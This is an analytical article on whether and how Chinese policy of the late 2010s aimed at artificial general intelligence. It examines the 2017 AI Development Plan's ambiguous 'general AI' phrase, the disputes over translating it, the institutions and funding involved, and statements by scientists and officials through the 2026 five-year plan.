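# How the Chinese government and Chinese companies approached artificial general intelligence in the late 2010s

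## AGI and China's AI system in the late 2010s

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can learn and reason across a wide range of tasks, by many definitions about as well as a human. It did not exist in the 2010s. Between 2015 and 2020, the Chinese government turned AI from one item among many in its technology plans into a national priority. On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 Plan), which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Ministries and cities followed with their own plans, while the big Chinese internet companies, which had started earlier, kept building laboratories.

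Analysts disagree about whether China set out to build AGI in 2017. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), holds that it did. Others hold that China pursued applied AI and had no distinct AGI policy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke expressed a similar view in The Wire China in 2025, writing that the country's top leaders had yet to make AGI a national priority.

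### AGI, narrow AI and strong AI

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" dates back to at least 1997, when a writer named Gubrud used it for systems that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reprints that definition along with many later, conflicting ones. A book and a conference series running since 2006 spread the term among researchers but did not settle its meaning. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) lists two common meanings: roughly human-like general intelligence, and intelligence that is not tied to a highly specific set of tasks. A machine could meet the second definition long before the first, so it matters which one a speaker means. The usual Chinese term, 通用人工智能 ("general AI"), can have either meaning.

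Narrow AI does one task or works in one domain. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *AI as IA* (2025) describes both Deep Blue and AlphaZero, a later Google program that plays Go, chess and shogi, as superhuman but unusable outside their games. An AGI would be able to learn chess and then draft a contract or diagnose an engine fault.

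Strong AI is an older term than AGI and less precisely defined. The philosopher John Searle used it for the idea that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind", with real understanding. *Scientists in silico?* (2017) illustrates the difference between weak and strong AI with image recognition: a weak AI sorts pictures into cars, flowers and cats, and a strong AI does the same while wondering how much the car costs. AGI is defined by what a machine can do, so a system might qualify as AGI without the inner life that strong AI requires in this sense. But usage varies. *The Language Labyrinth* (2023) treats strong AI and AGI as the same thing, while *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) describes them as fundamentally different. Chinese scientists of the period often spoke of strong AI, and those who rejected it may have been rejecting conscious machines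 rather than general ones.

### How far off AGI seemed

Before large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, most AI researchers thought human-level machines were decades away. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a poll of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that "high-level machine intelligence", a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, would exist by around 2040 to 2050.

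Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) set a harder test in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In May and June 2016 they asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 352 who replied gave, in aggregate, a 50% chance within 45 years (about 2061) and a 10% chance within nine. Some respondents were asked a logically similar question, when machines could take over every occupation, and they gave a 50% chance within 122 years. Answers that depend this much on wording are not much use as forecasts, but they do show that most of the field did not expect AGI soon.

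In the same survey, respondents who took their first degree in China gave a median forecast of 28 years, compared with 76 for those who took theirs in the United States. But many of the Asian respondents were by then studying or working outside Asia, so the difference is only weak evidence of opinion in Chinese laboratories and no evidence of opinion in Chinese ministries.

When the 2017 Plan was drafted, people in the field generally guessed that AGI would arrive in the middle of the century or later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median estimate was still 2060 in a 2022 survey and fell to 2047 in the next one, a year later. In 2026, Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

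### Who set goals, who held money and who did research

Xi Jinping, the Communist Party's general secretary, and the Politburo, its leading committee, set the political goals. The State Council turned these goals into national plans, and the ministries wrote the documents meant to implement them. Xi gave oversight of the 2017 Plan to Liu Yandong, the state councillor for science and technology. According to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), Liu had little background in technology and relied on the science agencies for the detail.

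In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), the China scholar Rogier Creemers compares Chinese policymaking to a champagne pyramid. The leadership defines one central problem, which at the time was the gap between the nation's material needs and its lagging productivity, and smaller problems spill down from it to the levels below. Creemers contrasts the Moon landing, which had a single clear objective, with the 2017 Plan, which had a long list of wishes. The Plan's drafters included some phrases only to placate parts of the bureaucracy whose consent they needed. He also warns against dismissing such plans as mere paper, because officials commit political capital to them and money follows. A phrase about general AI in an official document could therefore reflect a funded goal or a courtesy to somebody's research programme, and readers can't tell which from the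 phrase alone.

The ministries also competed with each other. A May 2016 action plan gave four agencies a mandate to advance the AI industry, but the 2017 Plan placed its implementation office under one of them, the Ministry of Science and Technology, and did not mention the other three. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, takes this as a sign of infighting and calls the image of a top-down, monolithic Chinese approach a myth. By the time the office opened, about fifteen other agencies were represented in it, and three of the participating organisations belonged to the military.

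Control of public money was just as divided:

- **The Ministry of Science and Technology** was a relatively small ministry, but it controlled most central government funding for research and development. Creemers and colleagues describe it as a waning institution that drove the 2017 Plan partly to stay relevant.
- **The National Natural Science Foundation**, which New America lists among the ministry's subordinate bodies, paid for basic research. In August 2017 it invited proposals on topics that included brain-inspired computing (hardware and methods modelled on biological brains) and hybrids of human and machine intelligence.
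- **The National Development and Reform Commission**, the central economic planner, set overall investment levels with the Ministry of Finance. It could also hand out grants to AI companies quickly and at its own discretion.
- **Local governments** announced some of the largest sums. Tianjin declared a fund of US$5 billion for the AI industry a month before the 2017 Plan appeared, and Hangzhou one of 10 billion yuan (about US$1.6 billion). These were announcements, not spending. Much local money went through guidance funds, which government bodies set up to draw private capital into favoured industries.

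The main state research institution was the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a national network of institutes. Its Institute of Automation in Beijing worked on pattern recognition and brain-inspired AI. Universities, above all Tsinghua and Peking, did much of the remaining research. The Chinese Academy of Engineering had more of an advisory role. It proposed the "AI 2.0" research programme, and one of its members, Pan Yunhe, led early work on a national AI strategy.

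In practical AI, though, companies were ahead of the state. The three largest were Baidu (search), Alibaba (online retail) and Tencent (social media). Baidu opened an institute for deep learning, the neural-network technique behind most recent progress, in 2013 and a Silicon Valley laboratory a year later. New America judged that leading state research bodies, including the Academy of Sciences, had no research facilities comparable to the companies'. Creemers and colleagues added that the companies held the data and could pay more for talent. There were also some 400 start-ups, including the chip designers Cambricon and Horizon Robotics. About 160 of the start-ups were in Beijing.

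The state and companies were involved in each other's AI work. Baidu led a national engineering laboratory for deep learning. In November 2017 the science ministry named four companies as a "National Team" and gave each a field: self-driving cars for Baidu, smart cities for Alibaba, medical imaging for Tencent and voice recognition for iFlytek. New America points out that none of this work was new and that officials seemed keen to take credit for it. Companies also had a minority voice in policy, supplying five of the 27 members of the ministry's AI advisory committee. Academics and state researchers filled most of the other seats.

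### Timeline, 2015–2020

Most of the dates below come from New America, Ding and *China's AI Agenda Advances*, an article in The Diplomat by the defence analyst Elsa Kania. The entries for 2018 and 2020 draw on DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* and the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. The accounts conflict on one date. Ding says AI joined the national list of megaprojects, which are large, centrally planned research programmes, in February 2017, while The Diplomat says May.

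| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Robin Li, head of Baidu, proposes a state-funded "China Brain" programme for AI |
| May 2015 | The State Council issues "Made in China 2025", an industrial plan that covers robotics and semiconductors |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol of South Korea at Go |
| May 2016 | Four agencies issue a three-year action plan for "Internet Plus" and AI |
| July 2016 | By this month, central authorities have approved the drafting of a national AI plan |
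| February or May 2017 | "AI 2.0" becomes the sixteenth megaproject for 2030 |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie of China |
| 20 July 2017 | The State Council releases the 2017 Plan |
| November 2017 | The science ministry launches the 2017 Plan's implementation and names the National Team |
| December 2017 | The industry ministry issues an AI action plan for 2018–2020 |
| September 2018 | Xi sends a letter of congratulations to the World AI Conference in Shanghai |
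| October 2018 | Xi leads a Politburo study session on AI |
| 2020 | The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opens with municipal and ministry backing |

### AlphaGo's effect on Chinese policy

AlphaGo, a program from Google's London-based AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one in 2016 and Ke Jie, the world's top player, by three to nil in 2017. Go originated in China, and experts had expected machines to need about another decade to master it. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) reports that Chinese authorities blocked live coverage of Ke Jie's defeat.

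Many writers call this China's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that pushed the United States into the space race. The claim is repeated more often than the direct evidence warrants. Ding cites two professors, consulted on the 2017 Plan, who used the phrase and said the result made officials immediately rethink AI strategy. Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* also relies on two professors who had advised the government, without naming them. Both accounts go back to a single New York Times report from July 2017, and Axios credits the same newspaper. The direct evidence therefore comes from only two people, though both were well placed to know.

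The timing partly supports their account. The central authorities approved work on a national plan within about four months of Lee Sedol's defeat. Ding reports that Baidu searches for "artificial intelligence" reached their 2016 peak right after the match, and that military thinkers held a workshop in April 2016 on its implications for command decisions. The timing does not fit the claim in the South China Morning Post's *China has a competitive AI game plan but success will need cooperation* that Ke Jie's defeat spurred China into a state-directed effort to catch up. When he lost in May 2017, the plan had been in drafting for most of a year and was less than two months from publication.

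The decision to write a plan had other causes as well. Robin Li had made his proposal a year before the first match, and the drafters built on Pan Yunhe's earlier research. The Obama administration published three reports on AI from October 2016, and some analysts see enough similarities between them and the plan to think the drafters knew them closely. The record supports little more than The Diplomat's statement that AlphaGo "catalyzed in part" the decision. AlphaGo was narrow AI, and a government alarmed by it might have wanted general intelligence or simply better applied systems, so the episode does not show which kind of AI the leadership wanted.

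## What official plans said about general AI

People arguing about whether China officially wanted AGI nearly always cite the 2017 Plan, and usually a single phrase in it. The Chinese original, the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), has six parts: the strategic situation, overall aims, tasks, resources, supporting measures and administration. The tasks take up most of the text.

### Targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

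The drafters set goals in three steps:

| | By 2020 | By 2025 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall position | In step with the world's advanced level | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications lead the world | Theory, technology and applications lead the world overall |
| Research | Important progress in big data, cross-media, swarm, hybrid and autonomous intelligence | Breakthroughs in AI that can learn autonomously | Major breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence |
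| Core AI industry | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| Related industries | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |
| Rules | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas | First system of laws and norms; ability to assess and control AI safety | More complete laws and norms |

Cross-media intelligence combines text, pictures and sound. Swarm intelligence means many people or machines solving problems together, often over the internet, and hybrid intelligence joins people and machines in one system.

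General AI does not appear in any of the three steps. The only numbers in them are for industry size, and the Plan gives no figure for public spending. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2018) put 1 trillion yuan at about US$150 billion.

The Plan's best-known target, for 2030, is less definite in Chinese than in English. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) translates the target as becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center". The adjective translated as "primary", 主要, can mean "main" or "major", and Chinese has no articles. The Plan also uses it for the world's major developed countries, in the plural, so the target could also be read as "a major world centre".

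### One phrase in Box 1

The term 通用人工智能 (general AI) occurs once in the Plan, in Box 1, which lists eight fields of basic theory for researchers to work on. The first field is "big data intelligence", and the last of its five topics is "data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI" (数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论). The other four are AI methods that combine data with human knowledge; models of cognition built around language and images; deep reasoning and creative AI; and decisions under incomplete information. The term does not appear in the main text's passage on big data intelligence, which covers unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data), reasoning and language understanding.

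DigiChina translates that last topic as "data-driven common AI data models and theories", while Matthew Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation in October 2025, translates it as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". Johnson's "mathematical" is the correct translation of 数学, and DigiChina's second "data" is a mistake. The difference between "common" and "general" matters more, because someone reading only DigiChina's version would have no reason to suspect that AGI was at issue.

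DigiChina's translators probably did not intend "common" as a judgement about AGI, because they also used it for 通用 in passages about computing models for swarm intelligence and about computing architectures and software. There 通用 means "usable for many purposes", as it does in the Plan's references to general-purpose chips and to technical standards shared by the military and civilians. The translation is imprecise elsewhere too. Wei Dai, commenting in August 2017 on the analysis by Creemers and colleagues, pointed out that the section on AI oversight always uses "security" for a Chinese word that can equally mean "safety".

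Grammar does not settle the meaning either. Chinese puts no spaces between words, so a reader cannot tell whether 通用 ("general") modifies "artificial intelligence" or "models". The phrase could mean mathematical models of general AI, or general mathematical models for AI, in which case it does not refer to general AI. The first reading is more natural today because 通用人工智能 is a fixed term, but it is harder to say how fixed the term was for a government drafter in 2017.

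A better clue is where the phrase appears, under big data intelligence. The plan lists that field among the basic theories "with clear applied objectives", in DigiChina's wording. It puts advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing in a separate group, for research that might change the whole paradigm of AI. If its drafters had thought of general AI as a distant and revolutionary goal, they would probably have put it in that second group.

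But the phrase's position is also weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. Whatever the phrase meant, the Plan put it under big data intelligence, a field in line for central funding. Big data intelligence comes first among the theories that the Plan assigns to the new AI megaproject, while brain-inspired computing belonged to a different megaproject.

### Passages that come close to AGI

Several other passages describe something like AGI without using the term. The boldest, which on its own comes close to defining AGI, is about hybrid intelligence. The drafters wanted systems whose learning and thinking would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". Box 1 explains hybrid intelligence as research that keeps a "human in the loop" and gets brains and machines to cooperate, so the intelligence that exceeds the human level is that of a person working with a machine. The planned platforms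 include cars that driver and computer steer together, online teaching, and safety support for nuclear power stations. Translation also affects how this passage reads. Hannas and Chang, two CSET analysts, write of a "merger" of human and artificial intelligence, where DigiChina has "hybrid" or "blended" for the same two characters, 混合.

The Plan also called for AI with "strong generalization capabilities". Johnson takes this, together with the phrase in Box 1, as proof that the Plan made "generalizable intelligence" a core research target. In machine learning, though, a system generalises if it performs well on examples it did not see in training, and any good face-recognition program has to do that. The passage is in the paradigm-changing group, so the drafters presumably hoped for more than better face recognition, but they did not specify how much more.

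"Autonomous learning", the research goal for 2025, is just as open to interpretation. Elsewhere, the Plan names "adaptive autonomous learning" as a field in which China already had the makings of a leap forward, so the term probably does not mean machines that can teach themselves anything a person can learn.

The Plan comes nearest to AGI in substance when it discusses brain-inspired AI. Its section on computer chips describes brain-inspired systems that understand what they perceive, grow in intelligence and reason with common sense. Narrow AI lacked common sense, so such a machine would be a long step towards a general one. This interest predated the AlphaGo matches. Hannas and Chang note that a 2006 state science plan already had brain science and cognition among its top priorities, nine years before AI first appeared in a ministry notification. The Plan's passage on language processing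 looks more significant now than it probably did then. It sets the goal of machines that understand and generate text in many styles, languages and domains, which is a fair description of a large language model, but the Plan treated language processing as one technology among eight.

The parts on risk mostly concern problems nearer than AGI. Regulators were to watch AI's effect on jobs in the short term and on social ethics in the long term. The agenda for international research includes an odd item, 机器人异化, which DigiChina translates as "robot alienation". Wei Dai guessed that it meant robots developing values alien to human ones. Another guess in the same discussion was that it meant workers losing their jobs to robots. If Wei Dai was right, the drafters had at least heard of a worry usually associated with AGI.

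The Plan gives far more space to applications than to all of this. For the "smart economy", it lists six new industries, from robots to wearable devices, and six existing sectors, from farming to household goods. For the "smart society", it covers education, medicine, care of the elderly, government offices, courts, cities, transport, environmental protection, policing and disaster warning. CFR, the American think tank, described the Plan as packed with "fantastical societal visions of the technology's applications". The statement of guiding ideology also emphasises applications, making the deep integration of AI with the economy, society and national defence its "primary line", though the same sentence makes innovation in AI science the "main direction of attack".

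The Plan sets no target, deadline or responsible body for general AI, though it sets targets and deadlines for many other things. Page counts are a cruder measure of general AI's importance, because basic theory takes fewer words to describe than applications across the economy. One line about general AI could also matter more than ten lines about an application such as smart orchards if it were funded.

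### The industry action plan for 2018–2020

The action plan that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued in December 2017 is much more concrete than the 2017 Plan. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) lists eight classes of product: connected cars, service robots, drones, medical imaging, video identification, voice systems, translation and smart home goods. Most have measurable targets for 2020. Face-recognition systems were to identify people correctly more than 90% of the time in complex moving scenes. Chinese speech recognition was to reach an average accuracy of 96%, and translation between Chinese and English was to exceed 85%. The camera mounts on consumer drones were to hold steady to within 0.005 degrees, and smart televisions were to make up over 90% of the market.

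The ministry listed sensors, neural-network chips and open-source software platforms under "core foundations". The chips were to perform 128 trillion operations a second. All these targets are for narrow AI or the equipment that runs it.

The action plan also helps show what "autonomous learning" meant at the time. The ministry expected breakthroughs in it by 2020 for service robots meant for cleaning, nursing and firefighting, which fits the modest sense of the term much better than the ambitious one.

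The action plan's omission of AGI is weak evidence about what the science ministry hoped for in the long run. An industry ministry writes product targets, and research into the mathematics of general AI would have been the science ministry's business. The action plan shows which parts of the 2017 Plan officials could turn into numerical targets within months.

### AGI or general-purpose AI

The case for reading the phrase as AGI comes mainly from William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang. In an interview with Kuo for The Diplomat, they listed doubts about the Chinese term as the first misconception they wanted to correct. They said that Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who spent years in China, popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s, and that his colleague Pei Wang proposed 通用人工智能 for the same concept. Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's word order but kept "AGI" because people might misread "GAI".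 Hannas and Chang also said their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese and English terms "used interchangeably", often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. They concluded that both sides were talking about the same end goal.

Given the term's origin, a Chinese AI specialist in 2017 probably knew that it could mean AGI. That doesn't establish that the drafters of the 2017 Plan meant AGI, because officials may use a term differently from the person who coined it. The Plan also lacks the "(AGI)" that writers add when they want to be sure readers take the term in that sense, which may be evidence against the AGI reading.

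CSET's reports differ in how they describe the goal. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) accept "artificial general intelligence" as a recognised translation of 通用人工智能, but prefer "general AI" because they find the usual label ambiguous and too closely tied to human-level machines. They argue that "general" describes the AI in the Chinese word order, so the phrase makes no claim about human-like "general intelligence". From hundreds of documents, they concluded that the Chinese term refers to a search for more broadly capable AI, which might match, fall short of or exceed human intelligence in some or all domains.

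A year later, CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* opened by stating that the 2017 Plan had announced China's intent to create "broadly capable artificial intelligence, also called 'artificial general intelligence' (AGI)". CSET's *Summary of “China’s Cognitive AI Research”* describes AGI as "long-regarded as AI's 'holy grail'" and says that China publicly claims to be building it. The subtitle of the same report, however, uses the term "General Purpose AI".

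The two reports can be reconciled if AGI means only "broadly capable AI", since the 2023 report then makes the same claim as the 2022 one under another name. But most English readers take AGI to mean a machine that matches people, the association Hannas and colleagues had warned about. Even with the weaker meaning, "announced" is a strong word for the last item in a list of research topics.

Hannas and colleagues also cite the Plan's goal of a "first mover advantage" (先发优势). They take it to imply an ever-widening lead, because AI may be able to produce better versions of itself. The phrase appears twice in the Plan, but the Plan contains nothing about AI designing its successors, and planners in many industries want to be early.

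Chan (2026), by contrast, argues in *Does China care about AGI?* that the Plan mentions general AI only "once in passing" and that Chinese policy texts use the term in a sense closer to "general-purpose AI". Ó hÉigeartaigh noted the same ambiguity in a June 2025 paper. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, an online discussion from 2026, cites an article whose title denies that the Plan included "a goal of building AGI". According to the discussion, the article argues that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is the better translation.

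The Plan's other uses of 通用 and the text around the phrase in Box 1 support this reading. Its weakness is that "general-purpose AI" was far from an everyday product in 2017. A single mathematical theory for AI that works across many purposes would have been a major advance on the narrow systems of the time, and some researchers would have called it a step towards AGI. The two readings were therefore closer in 2017 than they seem now that anyone can use a general-purpose chatbot. They differ over whether the drafters had human-level ability in mind, which is unclear from an entry of about nine words.

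Usage elsewhere in the Chinese state was already mixed. Irene and Westgarth, in *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance*, mention a 2019 opinion article in the *Procuratorate Daily*, the newspaper of China's top prosecutors, on who should bear criminal responsibility for the acts of "AGI robots". That question would not arise for software such as a translation app, so at least some official publications of the late 2010s used the idea in something near its strong sense, though an opinion article on criminal law does not set a research goal.

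### Johnson's case for an unbroken AGI policy

Johnson's article for the Jamestown Foundation is the fullest attempt to show that AGI was an official aim from the start. Johnson argues that the 2017 Plan made generalisable intelligence a "research horizon", that Xi's October 2018 Politburo session put the Plan's AGI objectives into practice, that cities adopted them from 2020, and that AGI had become an explicit national goal by 2025. Johnson sees frontier research and the spread of AI through the economy as parts of one strategy, in which deployment brings growth and legitimacy now while frontier research preserves the possibility of reaching AGI.

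A government that cares about smart factories can also care about AGI, though critics sometimes write as if it cannot.

The evidence from the early years is much too thin to support Johnson's argument. Johnson writes that the Plan "defines new-generation AI to include" general AI models, but the phrase appears in a box as one of dozens of topics, not in a definition. Johnson also writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" 通用人工智能 by name, but the article's own quotation from the Plan contradicts this. In 2018, Xi urged scientists to venture into AI's "uncharted zones" and to seek transformative and disruptive breakthroughs, wording that closely follows the Plan's first principle. Johnson concedes that Xi did not use the term but holds that the speech "presupposed AGI ambitions." It is hard to see what could count as evidence against an AGI policy if texts count as evidence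 for one whether or not they use the term.

The ambiguity of 通用 also makes later material easy to misread. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its units to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models". The ministry was contrasting 通用 with 专用, "for a special use", so "general" plainly means "not made for one industry" here. Johnson, however, treats the instruction as a sign that AGI had entered industrial policy.

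A translator who published an English version of Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025) makes the same complaint more generally, arguing that much of Johnson's evidence fits the general-purpose reading better. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, both of China's National Defense University, published the essay in the army newspaper *PLA Daily*. They spell out 通用人工智能 once and then use "AGI" throughout, and the editor's note above the essay describes AGI as human-level intelligence. This suggests that Chinese writers who mean AGI in the strong sense can make that clear, at least in 2025.

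### Official wording from 2023 to 2026

On 28 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo met to discuss the economy. The official summary included an instruction to attach importance to developing 通用人工智能 (general AI), build an environment for innovation and guard against risks. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* identified it as the first Politburo summary to promote general AI, and said general AI had not been an explicit priority before. Irene and Westgarth thought this was the first use of the phrase in a statement attributed to Xi. The press translated the phrase loosely as AGI, which Jiang and Feng, in the South China Morning Post, defined, also loosely, as "a more powerful version of current AI technologies".

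State newspapers then explained the term inconsistently. Heide quotes the *Economic Daily*, which defined general AI as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". Chan quotes a *People's Daily* article that contrasts general AI with narrow AI, and takes this contrast as support for the general-purpose reading. But the same passage goes on to say that general AI is "also known as strong AI" and can draw inferences as a person does, which is much closer to AGI. The Star's *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023) reports on a *People's Daily* commentary of June 2023, which predicted that general AI would have a major effect on production and daily life. The benefits it listed, in office work, drug development, remote sensing and weather forecasting, could come from any capable software.

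The city of Beijing issued measures to promote general AI within weeks. Heide found that they dealt mostly with large models, and above all with the shortage of computing power, which one document calls urgent. Chan thinks local governments used "general AI" and "AI" almost interchangeably. Johnson points to a passage in the same measures about exploring new paths to AGI through robots and brain-inspired systems. All three descriptions can be true of one document, since officials in 2023 had good reason to apply the term the Politburo had just endorsed to whatever they wanted to fund.

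The term was then missing from two texts in which an AGI policy should have been prominent. One was the official summary of the second Politburo study session on AI, which Xi led in April 2025. The headline of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) includes "Be Strongly Oriented Toward Applications". Helen Toner of CSET noted in DigiChina's *Forum* that the summary mentioned neither AGI nor general-purpose AI, and found it strikingly consistent with the party's earlier messages.

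In August 2025 the State Council issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, a ten-year policy for putting AI to use. It sets targets for smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. It also supports basic theory and new model architectures, but it does not mention general AI. Johnson writes that the policy "codified AGI-linked targets", but the targets are for how many people and firms use AI, and a country could meet them without AGI.

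The five-year plan published in March 2026 brought the term back. After encouraging work on multimodal AI, agents, robots and swarm intelligence, the drafters added 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore paths of development for general AI". This is stronger than the 2017 phrase because it appears in a plan for the whole country instead of a box of research topics, and because general AI is now the object of the sentence. It also fits the AGI reading better, since Chinese companies had already been selling general-purpose models for years and had no need to explore a path to them, although the drafters may have meant a path for developing the industry further. Even so, the phrase takes up less than half a sentence in some 140 pages. A good deal of the rest is more practical. DigiChina's *Forum* on the plan's technology policy, for example, highlights clauses meant to stop local officials from wasting money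 on data centres and to move companies to cloud computing.

This later wording cannot establish what the drafters meant in 2017. ChatGPT changed what "general AI" refers to by giving it an obvious example, which it had lacked before 2022. Chinese planners also tend to reuse established phrases, so the same characters can appear in nine years of documents while their intended meaning changes. Using the 2026 plan to interpret Box 1 assumes, without showing, that the meaning stayed the same.

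Later texts are somewhat better evidence, and they make it unlikely that the leadership committed to AGI in 2017. In 2023 the Politburo gave an instruction to start attaching importance to general AI, and Heide and others who followed Chinese policy closely treated it as new. That would have been odd if the leadership had already announced in 2017 that it intended to build AGI. It is still possible that some of the scientists who advised on the Plan had AGI in mind and got one line about it into the text, which is how Creemers describes other phrases getting in.

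## What scientists and officials said about general AI and its risks

Two months before the 2017 Plan was released, Chinese researchers were publicly debating how to reach general AI. At a Beijing conference on 21 and 22 May 2017, a panel discussed whether to continue with deep learning on big data or look for another route. According to the transcript in Huodongjia's *2017GAITC唇枪舌战* (2017), the moderator, Shan Shiguang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, asked whether deep learning was the ultimate solution to the problem of 通用人工智能 (general AI). The speakers included Huang Tiejun, who headed computer science at Peking University, and executives from two technology companies. Specialists who read the Plan's line about data-driven general AI that summer would probably have recognised the topic, but the officials who approved the text may not have.

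In February 2015, a translated American blog essay about the "singularity", the supposed moment when machines overtake human intelligence, spread widely on the messaging app WeChat. William Wang, a Chinese researcher then at Carnegie Mellon University, thought somebody in the field should answer it, and in June he wrote a Chinese-language column asking whether the singularity was science or junk.

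### Tan Tieniu's lecture

In late 2018 Tan Tieniu lectured on AI to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes laws between full sessions of China's legislature. Tan was a computer vision specialist and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. DigiChina has translated the full text, which is the best available record of what a leading scientist told senior officials about general AI in this period.

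Tan divided AI into specialised and general kinds. He said nearly all recent progress had been in specialised AI, because a single task with clear boundaries is relatively easy to model. A "truly complete" AI system would have to see, reason, plan and apply what it learns from one case to another, as a human brain can. He said general AI was still in its starting phase and had a long way to go. Existing systems perceived and learned well but were very weak at abstraction and reasoning.

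Little more than a year after the 2017 Plan, he also told Chinese legislators that general AI was "also known as strong AI, multi-domain intelligence". This definition covered both of the meanings analysts now argue over.

Tan called all-round human-level intelligence in machines the "grand ultimate goal" of the field, but he did so as part of a warning, straight after a history of AI's failures. He said several of the field's slumps had come from unrealistic aims, so planners should set staged goals that suited the current level of science and the economy. He complained that after AlphaGo's victory some local governments and investors had rushed into AI without a realistic plan, and that many people wrongly expected general intelligence very soon.

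Later in the lecture, Tan called the move from specialised to general AI an "inevitable trend" of the next generation. His examples of work on general AI were all foreign: a 2016 American government research plan, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and a Microsoft laboratory with more than 100 scientists. He ended with eight recommendations, including more basic research, home-grown chips and software, better training, and new laws. He did not recommend a programme to build general AI, although he did want basic research to draw on brain science.

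People took different points from the lecture, depending on what they were looking for. Hannas and colleagues quoted Tan's "inevitable trend" remark, from an article he published in 2019, as evidence that China's research establishment was working towards general AI. In the lecture, Tan made the same remark among repeated warnings against haste, which the quotation leaves out. Gregory Allen, an American analyst, quoted Tan at length on dependence on American technology and did not mention general AI.

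Tan described an "angel camp" that expected AI to bring a fourth industrial revolution and a "devil camp" that thought it more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He listed the belief that robots would rule the world within 30 years as a popular misconception. He treated nearer-term problems as real, such as privacy, discrimination, legal responsibility and the security of AI systems. He conceded that China lagged in regulating AI, and he wanted scientists to calm public "panic" about the technology.

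### Xi Jinping and the Politburo session

The Politburo study session of 31 October 2018 was unusual because it was about a specific technology, AI. According to CSET, these sessions take place roughly every six weeks, each on one policy issue, with a lecture by an outside expert and a speech by Xi. Hannas and colleagues counted only three sessions on a specific technology among the 70-odd held since 2012: AI in 2018, blockchain in 2019 and quantum computing in 2020. Lower officials also learn from the sessions what the leadership cares about, so the choice of AI showed them that it was a priority.

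In the official account, translated by DigiChina, Xi did not mention general AI, strong AI or human-level machines. Besides calling for frontier research, he wanted China to have core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands" and to let demand and the market guide development. The applications he listed included schools, hospitals, sport, housing, transport, elderly care, smart cities and public security. He told officials to analyse and prevent potential dangers, keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable", and strengthen research on legal and ethical questions. These instructions could apply to the risks of AGI as well as to narrower problems such as faulty face recognition.

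Gao Wen of Peking University gave the expert lecture, which the official account describes in one sentence. He may have discussed general AI, as Tan did with the legislators that season, but the public record does not show whether he did. The text of Xi's speech is also a summary written for publication. It does not mention AGI, so Xi probably did not want to announce an AGI goal, but it does not show what he privately thought of the idea.

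Hannas and colleagues find an earlier endorsement in a May 2016 speech, in which Xi called connectomics, the mapping of connections in the brain, a scientific frontier. They count such research as one of China's routes to general AI. Xi said connectomics could guide the development of "intelligent technology", but he mentioned this together with the treatment of brain disease.

### What Gregory Allen heard in 2018

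Allen made four trips to China in the second half of 2018, attending conferences and meeting diplomats, heads of military AI research, think-tank scholars and company executives. His account, CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), has sixteen main findings, none of them about AGI. The leaders he describes wanted China to be at the forefront of AI to gain economic and military power, and they wanted it to depend less on foreign suppliers. They thought China had almost caught up in research and products but was weak in top talent, technical standards, software platforms and chips.

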